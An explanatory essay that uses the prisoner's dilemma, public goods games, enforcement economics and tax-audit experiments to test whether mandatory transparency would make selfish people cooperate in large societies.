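# Does mandatory transparency make cooperation rational in large societies? The game-theoretic arguments

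## The claim and the prisoner's dilemma behind it

Mandatory transparency is a rule that makes people's transactions visible to others whether or not they consent. One argument for such a rule is that if everyone could see every deal, and cheats reliably suffered for cheating, even selfish people would keep their word to strangers. This is a claim in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It can be checked against the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the problem.

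The idea is old. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison with every cell in view of a central tower, on the premise that people behave better when they are watched more closely. Philosophy Now's *Seeing Through Transparency* asks what would happen if a whole society ran that way.

### What the defenders propose

The best-known modern version comes from *The Transparent Society* (1998) by David Brin, an American novelist who trained as a physicist. Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two near-future cities full of cameras. In one, the pictures go to the police. In the other, any citizen can view any camera in a public place and the ones inside police headquarters, while homes stay private. Street crime has nearly vanished from both. Brin prefers the second city because the police there have to behave too. Most of the chapter is about power rather than commerce, but Brin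 writes in one sentence that insisting on accountability is also how people keep some confidence that merchants aren't cheating them.

Brin came closer to calling for visible transactions in *Save Capitalism with Radical Transparency* (2009), which suggested finding out who owns what worldwide. It presented openness as the only way to let markets police themselves instead of regulating them worldwide. But it left business confidentiality and intellectual property intact, and his 1998 chapter rejects the view that candour is always better than secrecy. The strong claim, that everyone should see every transaction, therefore goes well beyond what Brin proposed.

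A post on the forum LessWrong is closer to it. *The Transparent Society*, which shares its title with Brin's book, calls radical openness "extremely good" and accepts that privacy would disappear. It argues briefly for everyday cooperation, saying that people who know more about each other can arrange more trades and trust each other more easily, and that criminals would stop getting away with their crimes. Open accounts of income and spending might also shame people into giving more to charity. The post ranks all of these benefits below preventing catastrophic weapons. It also acknowledges that a transparent society might harden into a single orthodoxy, lose a war to a secretive enemy, or find that its laws were never meant to be enforced consistently.

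Neither writer sets the argument out as a game. Put as one, it runs roughly like this:

1. If acts are visible, somebody detects the cheating.
2. Detection brings the cheat a cost, such as a fine, lost customers or a bad name.
3. The cost is larger than the gain from cheating.
4. So a self-interested person cooperates.

Each step can fail while the others hold. An offence caught on camera goes undetected if nobody checks the footage, and customers who keep buying after reading about a fraud do not punish the seller. For the first steps, Brin relies on early British camera schemes. In King's Lynn, by his account, sixty cameras sent pictures directly to police headquarters, and crime in or near the covered zones fell to one seventieth of its former level. This figure compares street crime before and after the cameras, without a comparison town, and is weak evidence about whether a stranger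 will honour a contract. King's Lynn also resembles his first city rather than his second, because the pictures went to the police.

### Why cheating pays between two people

Two people agree on a deal, and each then decides alone whether to keep to it (cooperate) or cheat (defect). Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory of large groups, writes the payoffs as follows, with the row player's first:

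| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1+g |
| **Defect** | 1+g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

Here g is the temptation gain, the extra a player gets by cheating a partner who cooperates, and ℓ is the sucker's loss, what a player loses by cooperating with a cheat. Both are positive. Wolitzky also requires g < 1+ℓ, so a cheat and a victim together get less (1+g−ℓ) than the 2 that a pair of cooperators gets. Otherwise, a pair could do at least as well by taking turns cheating each other.

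If the row player's partner cooperates, she gets 1 by cooperating and 1+g by defecting. If he defects, she gets −ℓ by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by g in the first case and by ℓ in the second. Game theorists call this choice dominant because it is the best one whatever the other player does. He reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0, although they would each have got 1 if both had cooperated.

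The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only his own payoffs, not the other's payoffs or whether the other is rational. Defecting therefore still gives a player the higher payoff when he learns more about the other's finances, plans or character. To make cooperation rational, transparency must either change what happens to a defector afterwards or let one player's choice depend on the other's.

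The same point limits a different economic argument in Brin's chapter. Brin quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who traces wars, failed negotiations and missed trades to uneven knowledge and thinks that people with the same information could negotiate changes that left everyone better off. Shared information could plausibly help people find such deals, but it doesn't ensure that they keep them, because players in a prisoner's dilemma can know all the payoffs and still cheat. Brin's chapter includes public goods and the inability to commit among the problems that contracts or politics could fix fairly easily once everyone had the same information. But a contract needs someone to enforce it, and the second premise is meant to provide that enforcer.

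The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dilemma with a simple trade. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Suppose each values the other's cap k times as much as their own, with k above 1. Rescaling to the table above gives g = ℓ = 1/(k−1). If k is 2, the temptation gain equals the whole gain from an honest swap. If k is 1.25, it is four times that gain. So the temptation to cheat, relative to the gain from an honest swap, is greatest in trades that leave both sides only slightly better off.

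### The same problem with many people

The many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma is the public goods game. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) uses it to model situations such as protest movements, where people who stay at home share in whatever the marchers win. Each of N people has one unit and either puts it into a common pool or keeps it. The pool is then multiplied by r, a number between 1 and N, and everyone gets an equal share of the result, whether or not they contributed.

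Suppose j of the other people contribute. Measured against a world where nobody does, a person then gets

- r(j+1)/N − 1 by contributing,
- rj/N by keeping the unit.

Keeping the unit is better than contributing it by 1 − r/N. This difference is positive because r is less than N, and it doesn't depend on j, so keeping the unit is the dominant strategy. Yet if everyone keeps their unit, each player gets 0, and if everyone contributes, each gets r − 1, which is positive because r is more than 1. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* gives an example with four players and a multiplier of 2, where each dollar put into the pot returns 50 cents to the contributor.

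The link with the two-person game is close. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) describes one round of the group game as equivalent to each member playing a two-person dilemma with every other member, at least in a population without structure. The temptation can therefore go on the same scale. Setting the payoff from universal cooperation to 1 gives

g = (1 − r/N) / (r − 1).

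With r = 2, this is 0.5 for four people and 0.998 for a thousand. So if the multiplier stays fixed, the incentive to defect grows with the size of the society but never reaches 1. Even that growth is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Brennan and Brooks that in realistic cases, where each further unit of the public good is worth less than the last, the incentive to defect grows with the number of cooperators, not the number of players.

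Either way, the gain from defecting doesn't explain why villages often manage cooperation that cities find hard. Differences in information might. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) observes that members of small groups can see accurately what each person does, and the threat of exclusion or punishment is powerful, while people in large groups know less about each other's past. This is why visibility looks like what large societies are missing. Brin himself calls his second city a "vast but easily spanned village".

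### The only rational choice, or one of several

"Cooperation becomes rational" can mean two things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The one-off prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect.

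Other games have more than one equilibrium. In a coordination game that Ye and colleagues describe, two people get 1 each if both follow one convention, 1+α each if both follow another, and nothing if they fail to match. Both conventions are equilibria. Even when α is large, a person whose partner follows the worse convention does best to follow it too.

A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of this kind. Suppose g is 0.5, ℓ is 2, and every defector is sure to receive a penalty of 1. The penalty is twice the temptation gain, so the third premise of the argument holds. Against a cooperator, honesty now yields 1 and cheating yields 0.5. Against a defector, honesty yields −2 and cheating yields −1. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and a rational player who expects her partner to cheat will still cheat. A penalty of 3 would make cooperation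 dominant, meaning it is the better choice against either kind of partner. The third premise, as people usually put it, accounts for the temptation to cheat a cooperator but not for the fear of being cheated.

The gap widens when people interact repeatedly, the case that most of the theory treats. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period from now on is worth 10 today. Monitoring is what players learn about past actions. In Wolitzky's terms, it is perfect if everyone sees every action without error, public if everyone sees the same, possibly noisy, signal, and private if different people see different things. With perfect monitoring and a high enough δ, cooperation can be an equilibrium (the folk theorem), but so can permanent defection.

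Wolitzky notes that such results assume the players coordinate on the desired equilibrium. Bowles and Gintis, whom he cites, call this the problem of the "missing choreographer". The problem may well be worse in larger groups, and in 2022 Wolitzky knew of no work on that question for repeated games. Proving that cooperation is an equilibrium under transparency shows that it can last once people expect it, but a defender needs a further argument to show that transparency would bring about cooperation in a society of suspicious people.

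### What "transparent" leaves open

In a model, the monitoring structure specifies exactly who learns what, and with what error. The term "transparency" is much less precise, because it doesn't separate what is visible from who sees it, how accurately they see it, and who acts on it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the relevant information is whether each side kept the deal. A public ledger of payments would show that the buyer paid, but not that the goods arrived in the promised condition. In the public goods game, everyone might see the size of the pool without knowing who withheld contributions.

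In 2016, Brin contrasted Singapore, where the government was deploying sensors and cameras across the city, with Estonia, where citizens can find out which official opened their records. The difference matters a great deal for whether citizens can monitor officials. But as Brin describes them, neither system lets a buyer look up how an unfamiliar seller treated his last customer, which the buyer would want to know before trading.

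Transparency also doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that people already argue endlessly over videos, with half the world certain that the footage proves a claim and the other half certain that it refutes it. Brin's chapter mentions opponents of public sex-offender registers who cite people listed by mistake. Such errors harm innocent people and also weaken the incentive to cooperate, because punishing honest people lowers the payoff from cooperating and narrows the gap between it and the payoff from cheating.

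Someone also has to act on what transparency reveals. Arnold Kling, discussing Brin's book for Econlib in 2013, read it as asking for both open government and citizens who are vigilant and effective in challenging officials. Another LessWrong commenter asked how much it helps to watch the police when they still have all the guns. Brin's favourite illustration, from *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008), makes this step look easy. He points out that diners in an open restaurant rarely eavesdrop on each other, because the other diners would catch them. But in a restaurant the victim and the offender are in the same room, everyone agrees that snooping is rude, and a glare takes no effort. Punishing a dishonest seller a thousand miles away takes time or money, and the benefit goes mostly to his future customers. Punishment is therefore another public goods game, in which a self-interested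 person may prefer to leave the work to somebody else.

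## Detection and penalties in a one-off exchange

This analysis assumes for now that an authority punishes cheats, leaving aside the question of who would volunteer to do it. Two strangers make one deal and never meet again. If one of them cheats, the authority catches and punishes him with probability p, and the penalty lowers his payoff by F. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this is as bad as a certain loss of pF.

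How much visibility adds to p depends partly on who already knows about the offence. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of policing and fines, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out that the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it. They suggest that this may explain why contracts are mostly enforced privately. The victim of a broken private deal may still lack proof. But when a firm hides income from the tax office, there may be nobody with a grievance who knows about it.

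In both cases p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a system records every deal, an inspector looks at 5% of the records, and 80% of the cheats he finds end up paying. Then p is 4%. If the system recorded only half of the deals, p would be 2%. Full recording doubles the risk to a cheat but still leaves him a 96% chance of escaping the penalty.

### How large the expected penalty has to be

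Cheating an honest partner now yields 1+g−pF, while cooperating with him yields 1. Cheating a cheat yields −pF, while cooperating with him yields −ℓ. So cooperation is the better reply to an honest partner if pF exceeds g, and to a cheat if pF exceeds ℓ. It is dominant only if pF exceeds both. The table shows the results for two kinds of deal and two sizes of expected penalty.

| Deal | pF | Against a cooperator: cooperate / defect | Against a defector: cooperate / defect | Result |
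|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 | 0.7 | 1 / 0.8 | −1 / −0.7 | Two equilibria: both cooperate or both defect |
| g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 | 1.2 | 1 / 0.3 | −1 / −1.2 | Cooperation is dominant |
| g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 / 1.3 | −0.5 / −0.7 | Chicken: each does best by doing the opposite of the other |
| g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 / 0.8 | −0.5 / −1.2 | Cooperation is dominant |

In the top row, the outcome depends on trust. A player who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability x does better by cooperating if x is above (ℓ−pF)/(ℓ−g), which is 60% here. If the authority raises the expected penalty to 0.9, the threshold falls to 20%. A penalty too small to make cooperation dominant can therefore still help by reducing how much trust people need.

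The third row is the game of chicken, in which each player wants to cheat only if the other is honest. It has two equilibria in which one player cheats and the other cooperates anyway, because the cheated player loses 0.5 by cooperating but would lose 0.7 by cheating back. In a large population of strangers who meet at random and cannot agree on who gives way, the only equilibrium has 40% of people cooperating. Everybody then averages 0.1, barely more than the 0 they would get if there were no penalties and everybody cheated. In this game the share of cooperators rises smoothly with the penalty, reaching 80% at pF = 0.9.

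Some deals, such as the swap of caps, have no middle zone because g and ℓ are equal, which leaves a single threshold. Swaps that barely benefit either side need the heaviest penalties relative to the gain from an honest swap, and they are also the deals an authority would least want to spend money on.

The public goods game also has a single threshold. Contributing is dominant whenever the expected penalty exceeds 1−r/N, the advantage of keeping one's unit. That advantage is always less than one unit, so an expected fine equal to the missing contribution is enough in a society of any size. However, the difficulty of reaching a given p may well change with size.

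### When the authority punishes the wrong people

An authority that makes mistakes also punishes some people who kept their word. If it punishes an honest player with probability q, that player loses qF on average and a cheater loses pF, so the deterrent is the difference, (p−q)F. In the deal with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, if F is 1.5 and p is 80%, the deterrent without false accusations is 1.2 and cooperation is dominant. At q = 20% the deterrent falls to 0.9, and mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again. At q = 50% it is 0.45, which is below the temptation gain, so the players are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

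Polinsky and Shavell derive the same result using the example of police who stop drivers at random and test them for alcohol. Let p be the chance of a stop and f the fine, and suppose the test wrongly clears a drunk driver with probability εA and wrongly convicts a sober one with probability εC. The deterrent is (1−εA−εC)pf. Both kinds of error weaken it equally, although public debate tends to treat wrongful acquittals as a threat to deterrence and wrongful convictions as a matter of justice.

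More visibility could raise both p and q. Suppose cameras everywhere raise the chance of catching a cheat (p) from 40% to 80%, but officials who act on every suspicious clip also raise the rate of false accusation (q) from 5% to 50%. The difference between p and q shrinks from 35 to 30 percentage points, so the society deters cheating less even though it catches cheats twice as often.

Raising F restores deterrence but also harms honest people. If p is 80%, q is 40% and ℓ is 1, cooperation becomes dominant only when F exceeds 2.5. An honest trader then loses at least 1 on average through false accusations, which cancels her entire gain from an honest deal, so she does no better than if she hadn't traded. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that mistaken convictions drive people out of an activity. They also note that when officials imprecisely measure whether people meet a legal standard of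 care, people often take excessive care to avoid being found in breach.

### Rare checks and heavy fines

The argument most awkward for defenders of visibility comes from the founding essay of the modern economics of crime, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). It assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in another way. A risk-neutral offender weighs the penalty multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of losing 2, a 6% chance of losing 20 and a 0.6% chance of losing 200 therefore deter him equally, because the expected loss is 1.2 in each case.

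Raising the chance of detection costs the authority more than raising the penalty, because catching people takes police, judges and juries, while a larger fine costs little more to impose than a smaller one. Becker concludes that with risk-neutral offenders, the social loss from crime is smallest when p, the probability of being caught, is close to zero and the penalty is correspondingly large. On this reasoning, a society could make cooperation rational while observing almost nothing of what its members do.

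The conclusion depends on fines being unlimited. Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine at a person's wealth, since he cannot pay more than he owns. If cooperation requires an expected penalty of 1, an authority must catch a trader worth 20 a little over 5% of the time, and a trader worth 2 more than half the time. If the trader is worth 0.8, no fine will deter him even under perfect surveillance, and the authority has to threaten something else, such as prison, which is expensive. So visibility matters most for people with some wealth but not much, at least where money is the only penalty.

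Visibility can also reduce the penalty the authority needs. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. If the authority learns of the tank only when it ruptures, it must charge the owner $10 million, which he may be unable to pay in full. If it can see the tank beforehand, it needs to charge only $1 million for using it.

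If people dislike risk, rare and ruinous fines also burden everyone who might have to pay, including innocent people if the authority makes mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell show that if raising p were free, the best policy would be to catch every offender and charge a fine equal to the harm. This is probably enforcement theory's best argument for mandatory transparency, and it gets stronger as recording gets cheaper. It also suits the prisoner's dilemma, because an honest partner who is cheated ends up 1+ℓ worse off, and a certain fine of that size exceeds both ℓ and the temptation gain g, which is assumed to be less than 1+ℓ. But when detection costs something, in their model it is best to tolerate some offences, since the last few are not worth the expense of preventing.

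Becker thought that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty, which in his model means that they like risk. He cited a remark by an English judge and estimates by Smigel and by Ehrlich for seven felonies across American states, in which probability usually had the larger effect. If he is right, visibility that raises the probability of conviction by a given percentage deters more crime than raising the penalty by the same percentage. However, the estimates compare states, and a state with a lot of crime may convict a smaller share of its offenders because its police are busy. The estimates could therefore partly reflect the effect of crime on conviction rates.

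### Inspectors who can choose whether to look

The analysis so far treats p as a number that the authority sets, but p often depends on inspectors who would prefer not to inspect. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, contrasts the decision to stay at home when rain is likely and one has no umbrella with the decision to speed when the police might be on patrol. The police respond to how much people speed, while the rain is unaffected by who stays at home. Tsebelis calls it the Robinson Crusoe fallacy to analyse the driver's decision as if the police were as unresponsive as the weather.

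A small example shows why this matters. A trader gains 0.5 by cheating and pays a penalty of 2 if an inspector checks him. A check costs the inspector 0.1, and catching a cheat is worth 0.5 to him. If inspectors always checked, nobody would cheat and checking would be a waste. If they never checked, everybody would cheat and checking would pay. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

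- Inspectors check 25% of the time, because 0.25 × 2 equals the trader's gain of 0.5.
- Traders cheat 20% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.5 equals the inspector's cost of 0.1.

If the penalty doubles to 4, inspectors need to check only 12.5% of the time to keep traders indifferent, and in equilibrium they check at that rate. Traders still cheat 20% of the time, because that figure depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. The heavier penalty therefore reduces inspection but not cheating. Tsebelis states more generally that when a game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, changing one player's payoffs changes the opponent's behaviour but not that player's own.

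The result holds only if the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating and does not affect the inspector's payoff. With a smaller penalty, everyone cheats anyway. If inspectors kept the fines, a larger fine would give them more reason to inspect and cheating would fall, though paying inspectors this way creates other problems.

By the same arithmetic, transparency can reduce cheating where heavier penalties cannot. If good records cut the cost of a check from 0.1 to 0.02, the equilibrium rate of cheating drops from 20% to 4%, while the rate of inspection stays at 25%. Anyone who accepts Tsebelis's objection to relying on severe penalties therefore has a reason to favour transparency, provided that it lowers the cost of inspection and doesn't give inspectors more records than they can handle.

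The other solution is for the inspector to commit to an inspection rate in advance. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the authority first decides how much to spend on detection, and potential offenders then respond to the resulting detection probability p. If an inspector commits to checking 26% of traders, with a penalty of 2, cheating is unprofitable and nobody cheats. If catching a cheat undoes 0.5 of harm, these inspections cost 0.026 per trader, compared with 0.1 for inspections and uncorrected cheating together in the equilibrium without commitment. With commitment, doubling the penalty lets the inspector halve inspections without weakening deterrence, as in Becker's trade-off.

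If a commitment to inspect deters all cheating, each inspection becomes pointless, and an inspector who skips one saves 0.1 and misses nothing. A fixed budget or a lottery that selects the files can hold him to the plan. Automatic recording goes further, because software can compare both parties' accounts of every deal without anyone deciding whether each check is worth the effort. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) describes a partial version in Chile, where the tax authority compared returns with the outside information it had on file, wrote to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers a year with the largest discrepancies, and withheld their refunds until they had resolved them.

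### What tax offices learn from paper trails

Taxation provides some of the best evidence on how people behave when an authority can see what they do. Paying tax is much like contributing in a public goods game, and tax offices can run larger experiments than any laboratory could. In these studies officials can see the records but neighbours cannot, so we cannot infer from them what would happen if a government published everyone's return.

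Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. According to Pomeranz's summary of the results, evasion was low except on the small fraction of income that no third party, such as an employer or a bank, had separately reported to the government.

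The penalty model predicts this, because a false statement about wages is almost certain to contradict the employer's report, which makes p high. But people are not randomly assigned types of income. Those whose income nobody else reports may differ from employees in honesty as well as in opportunity, and comparing types of income doesn't separate the two.

Pomeranz's study of value-added tax in Chile comes closer to separating them, because it compares different sales by the same firm. A Chilean firm paid 19% on the difference between its sales and its input costs. A firm buying supplies wanted a receipt because it reduced the firm's own tax bill, and that receipt was also evidence of the supplier's sale. The buyer gained by overstating the price, while the seller gained by understating it. Shoppers had no tax to deduct and so no reason to ask for a receipt, which meant that the paper trail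 covered sales between firms but not the final sale to a consumer.

The experiment covered 445,734 firms. Starting in December 2008, the tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying that it had selected them for analysis and might summon them for an audit if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. Median tax payments among the firms warned of an audit rose by about 12% at first, then gradually returned to the level of the firms without a letter after about fifteen months. Over the first four months, the average effect on the median was 7.6%. Two further groups of about 18,500 firms each received either an appeal to civic duty or a neutral notice about the tax authority's website. Neither letter produced a comparable increase, so the threat of an audit was what raised payments.

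Pomeranz looked at the 133,156 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The letter made these firms 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than in the same month of the previous year. For sales to other firms, the increase was 0.12 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An auditor can catch false figures more easily where there is a paper trail, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the threat should have had more effect on sales to other firms. Because it had less, Pomeranz infers that firms had been hiding less of those sales to begin with.

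The inference is clever but indirect, because the authority randomised the threat and not the paper trail. It holds only if firms had no other reason to correct their consumer sales first. They might, for example, have thought the letter was aimed at their shop sales, though Pomeranz's interviews while testing the wording did not suggest this.

A second experiment tested whether warning a firm of an audit changed the tax its trading partners declared. The authority chose 5,600 very small firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half that an audit was coming. Because of administrative delays and a large earthquake, it audited only about 27% of them, and it used their books to identify their trading partners. Compared with suppliers of the unwarned firms, suppliers of the warned firms became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more tax than a year earlier. The warned firms'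 business customers showed no significant change. A rumour about audits would presumably have reached customers as well as suppliers, so the pattern suggests that the suppliers were responding to the receipts.

These small firms had been subject to the same paper trail before the warning, and they had still evaded tax. Most Chilean firms kept handwritten books that officials saw only during an audit. Pomeranz concludes that "self-enforcement" is a misleading name, because the records deter evasion only when firms believe that someone may check them. Nationally, official estimates of evasion since 1990 ranged from 12% to 27% of the tax due. Pomeranz also warns that sending threatening letters without real audits could undermine the authority's credibility, which is an example of the commitment problem.

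### Moving the cheating off the record

A person who faces a high p on recorded deals may cheat off the record instead of stopping. Suppose that going off the record costs him k, perhaps because he loses a tax deduction, and leaves a smaller chance p₀ of getting caught. Deterrence then requires both pF and p₀F + k to exceed his gain from cheating. If his gain is 0.5, an expected penalty of 1.2 is enough to deter him from cheating on recorded deals. But if k is 0.2 and p₀F is 0.1, cheating off the record has an expected cost of only 0.3, so he still comes out ahead, and improving the records further will not stop him.

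The Chilean tax shows when hiding a transaction is profitable. Suppose a shop buys goods for 100 and sells them for 150. If the shop and its supplier hide only the transaction between them, the supplier saves 19 in tax and the shop loses a deduction of 19, so together they gain nothing. If the shop also hides its sales to consumers, it saves 28.5 on those and gives up the 19, so both firms are better off. Concealment therefore starts at the consumer end of the chain, where sales go unrecorded, and Pomeranz notes that it can spread upwards. Some governments have tried to get these sales recorded by fining customers who don't ask for receipts, or by entering receipts in a lottery.

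Becker observed that cash has an advantage over cheques in illegal deals because it leaves no record. He noted that currency in the United States rose from 5% of consumer spending in 1929 to 8% in 1965, even as other forms of credit spread, and suggested that an unusual growth in illegal activity could explain the rise. This is weak evidence at best, since people also hold cash for other reasons.

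Displacement of this kind is easier when the victim is outside the deal. A shop and its supplier can agree to hide a sale from the tax office because both profit. But a buyer who fears being cheated has good reason to insist on a record, and a seller who refuses one gives her grounds for suspicion. Between two trading partners, the more serious problem is usually that the record doesn't cover everything that matters. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory whose pollution depends both on installing a scrubber, which an inspector can easily verify, and on cleaning it carefully, which he may not be able to verify. A rule that penalises only a missing scrubber gives the firm too little reason to clean the one it has. Similarly, a builder whose contract puts delivery dates but not workmanship on the public record can finish on time and save money by doing poorer work where the buyer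 won't see it.

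## Knowing a partner's choice or character in advance

Penalties come after the cheating, and somebody has to impose them. If people could tell beforehand that a partner was going to cheat, they could protect themselves by defecting too, and even a single encounter between strangers might not need an authority to punish cheating. Whether this foresight would make honesty rational depends on exactly what people can see.

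Seeing a partner's move does not by itself make cooperation rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from David Hume, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. But the farmer who is helped first has no selfish reason to return the help. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their crops. Defecting is the better reply to either move, so defection remains the only equilibrium even with perfect knowledge of the other's move.

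### Choosing a character instead of a move

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would choose a disposition and let others see it. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people who share her disposition and defects against everyone else, while a "straightforward maximiser" always defects. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, writes this as a game in which the players choose dispositions. With the payoffs used so far, it looks like this:

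| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Straightforward** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A constrained maximiser never does worse than a straightforward one, and does better when the partner is constrained too. Two constrained maximisers are in equilibrium, because if one became straightforward, the other would see it and defect. Two straightforward maximisers are also in equilibrium, but either could change without losing anything.

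Real people can read each other only partly. Suppose a share x of the population is constrained, two constrained people recognise each other with probability s, and a constrained person mistakes a cheat for one of her own kind with probability m. She then averages xs − (1−x)mℓ, while a cheat averages xm(1+g). Being constrained pays better if

s/m > 1 + g + ℓ(1−x)/x.

For honesty to be profitable in the deal with g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1 when half the population is constrained, people must be at least 2.5 times as likely to recognise a fellow cooperator as to trust a cheat by mistake. The required ratio rises to 10.5 when only a tenth of the population is constrained. Moderate skill at judging character can therefore keep honesty profitable where it is common, but may not be enough to establish it where it is rare.

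The economist Robert Frank suggested a possible origin for this skill in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as guilt make people keep deals they would gain by breaking, and that visible signs of emotion let others know whom to trust. Wärneryd cites the psychologist Paul Ekman's report that people find it hard to keep their facial expressions from revealing a lie, but doubts that evolution would preserve such a reliable sign. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would do better than any of them. This objection is strongest for signs that are easy to copy. A sign that defectors can imitate only some of the time could still satisfy the inequality above.

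Gauthier's view of rationality also has a problem. When two constrained maximisers have recognised each other and are about to cooperate, either could still gain g by defecting. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it follows from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. But game theory usually judges each choice by its own payoff, and by that standard each player should defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention that it would pay her to ignore. The argument works only if people can see something that binds their partner to cooperate.

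### Why complete transparency is impossible

Wärneryd's main objection is that Gauthier's game leaves out most of the possible dispositions. Someone might also cooperate with everybody, or only with straightforward maximisers. Adding these two makes four dispositions, but each must then specify a response to all four, and there are sixteen ways to do that.

No list of decision rules can be complete if each rule on it must give a move against every rule on it. For any such list, we can define a new rule that, when it meets a listed rule, does the opposite of what that rule does against itself. The new rule differs from each listed rule in its move against that rule, so it isn't on the list. Therefore no game can allow every possible decision rule and also let the players see each other's rules in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. If one player's rule is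 "do the same as my partner" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both.

One remedy, from the game theorist Nigel Howard, is to arrange the rules in levels, so that a player's rule can respond only to rules from the level below. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium at the third level, where one player imitates the other's choice and the other cooperates only with an imitator. But it isn't clear how two strangers would decide which of them imitates.

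Wärneryd instead restricts what people see. In one of his examples, each player can tell only which of two groups the partner's rule belongs to. The first group contains the rules that cooperate with members of that group, and the second contains the rules that defect against them. It is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate with the first group and defect against the second. They need to know "what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator", in Wärneryd's words, but not everything about each other, and their rules can differ. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so seeing the groups makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

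### Players who expect their intentions to show

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, need much less than a visible character. Their player intends to cooperate and believes that if she changes her mind, her partner will notice with probability α and defect too. In the simplest case she is otherwise sure that her partner will cooperate. She gets 1 by cooperating and an average of (1−α)(1+g) by switching to defection, so cooperation pays if

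α ≥ g/(1+g).

For g = 0.5, the threshold is one third. At that value, a cheat has a two-thirds chance of getting 1.5, for an average of 1, which is what an honest player gets. In the swap of caps, where each person values the other's cap k times as much as their own, the threshold is 1/k. It is 50% if k is 2 and 80% if k is 1.25, so the deals that barely benefit either side again need the most visibility.

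The threshold is higher if the player doubts that her partner will cooperate. Capraro and Halpern write β for the probability that he will cooperate if he notices nothing. In their version of the dilemma, where g and ℓ are equal, the condition becomes αβ ≥ g/(1+g). At g = 0.5 and β = 0.8, α must be at least 42%. If ℓ is 1 instead of 0.5, α must be at least 50%, because she loses more if he defects when she cooperates.

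The same reasoning applies to the public goods game. Let ρ stand for r/N, the amount that each contributed unit returns to every member. A player who withholds her unit gains 1−ρ, but each person who notices withholds a unit too, and that costs her ρ. If she expects everyone else to contribute, she does best to contribute as long as at least (1−ρ)/ρ people would notice on average. Capraro and Halpern's general condition is αβρ(N−1) ≥ 1−ρ. They conclude that cooperation gets easier as the group grows, which is true if ρ stays the same. If the multiplier stays the same instead, it gets harder:

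| Group size | Others who must notice if ρ stays at 0.5 | Others who must notice if r stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 10 | 1 of 9 (11%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| 1,000 | 1 of 999 (0.1%) | 499 of 999 (50%) |

For ρ to stay at 0.5 in a society of a thousand, the pool must multiply contributions by 500. A few goods may do this, such as a discovery that everyone can use at once. But if a fund doubles contributions, half the society would have to notice one person's change of mind before making their own contributions.

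The model depends on what the player believes, whether or not her partner can really see anything. Capraro and Halpern use it to explain why people cooperate with anonymous strangers in laboratories, where their intentions are hidden. They suggest that people carry over expectations from face-to-face dealings, and cite work by Gilovich and colleagues showing that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. In an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, 63% of people defected when they didn't know their partner's choice and 90% did when they knew it. This also fits the model, since a player's change of mind can't affect her partner's choice once that choice is fixed.

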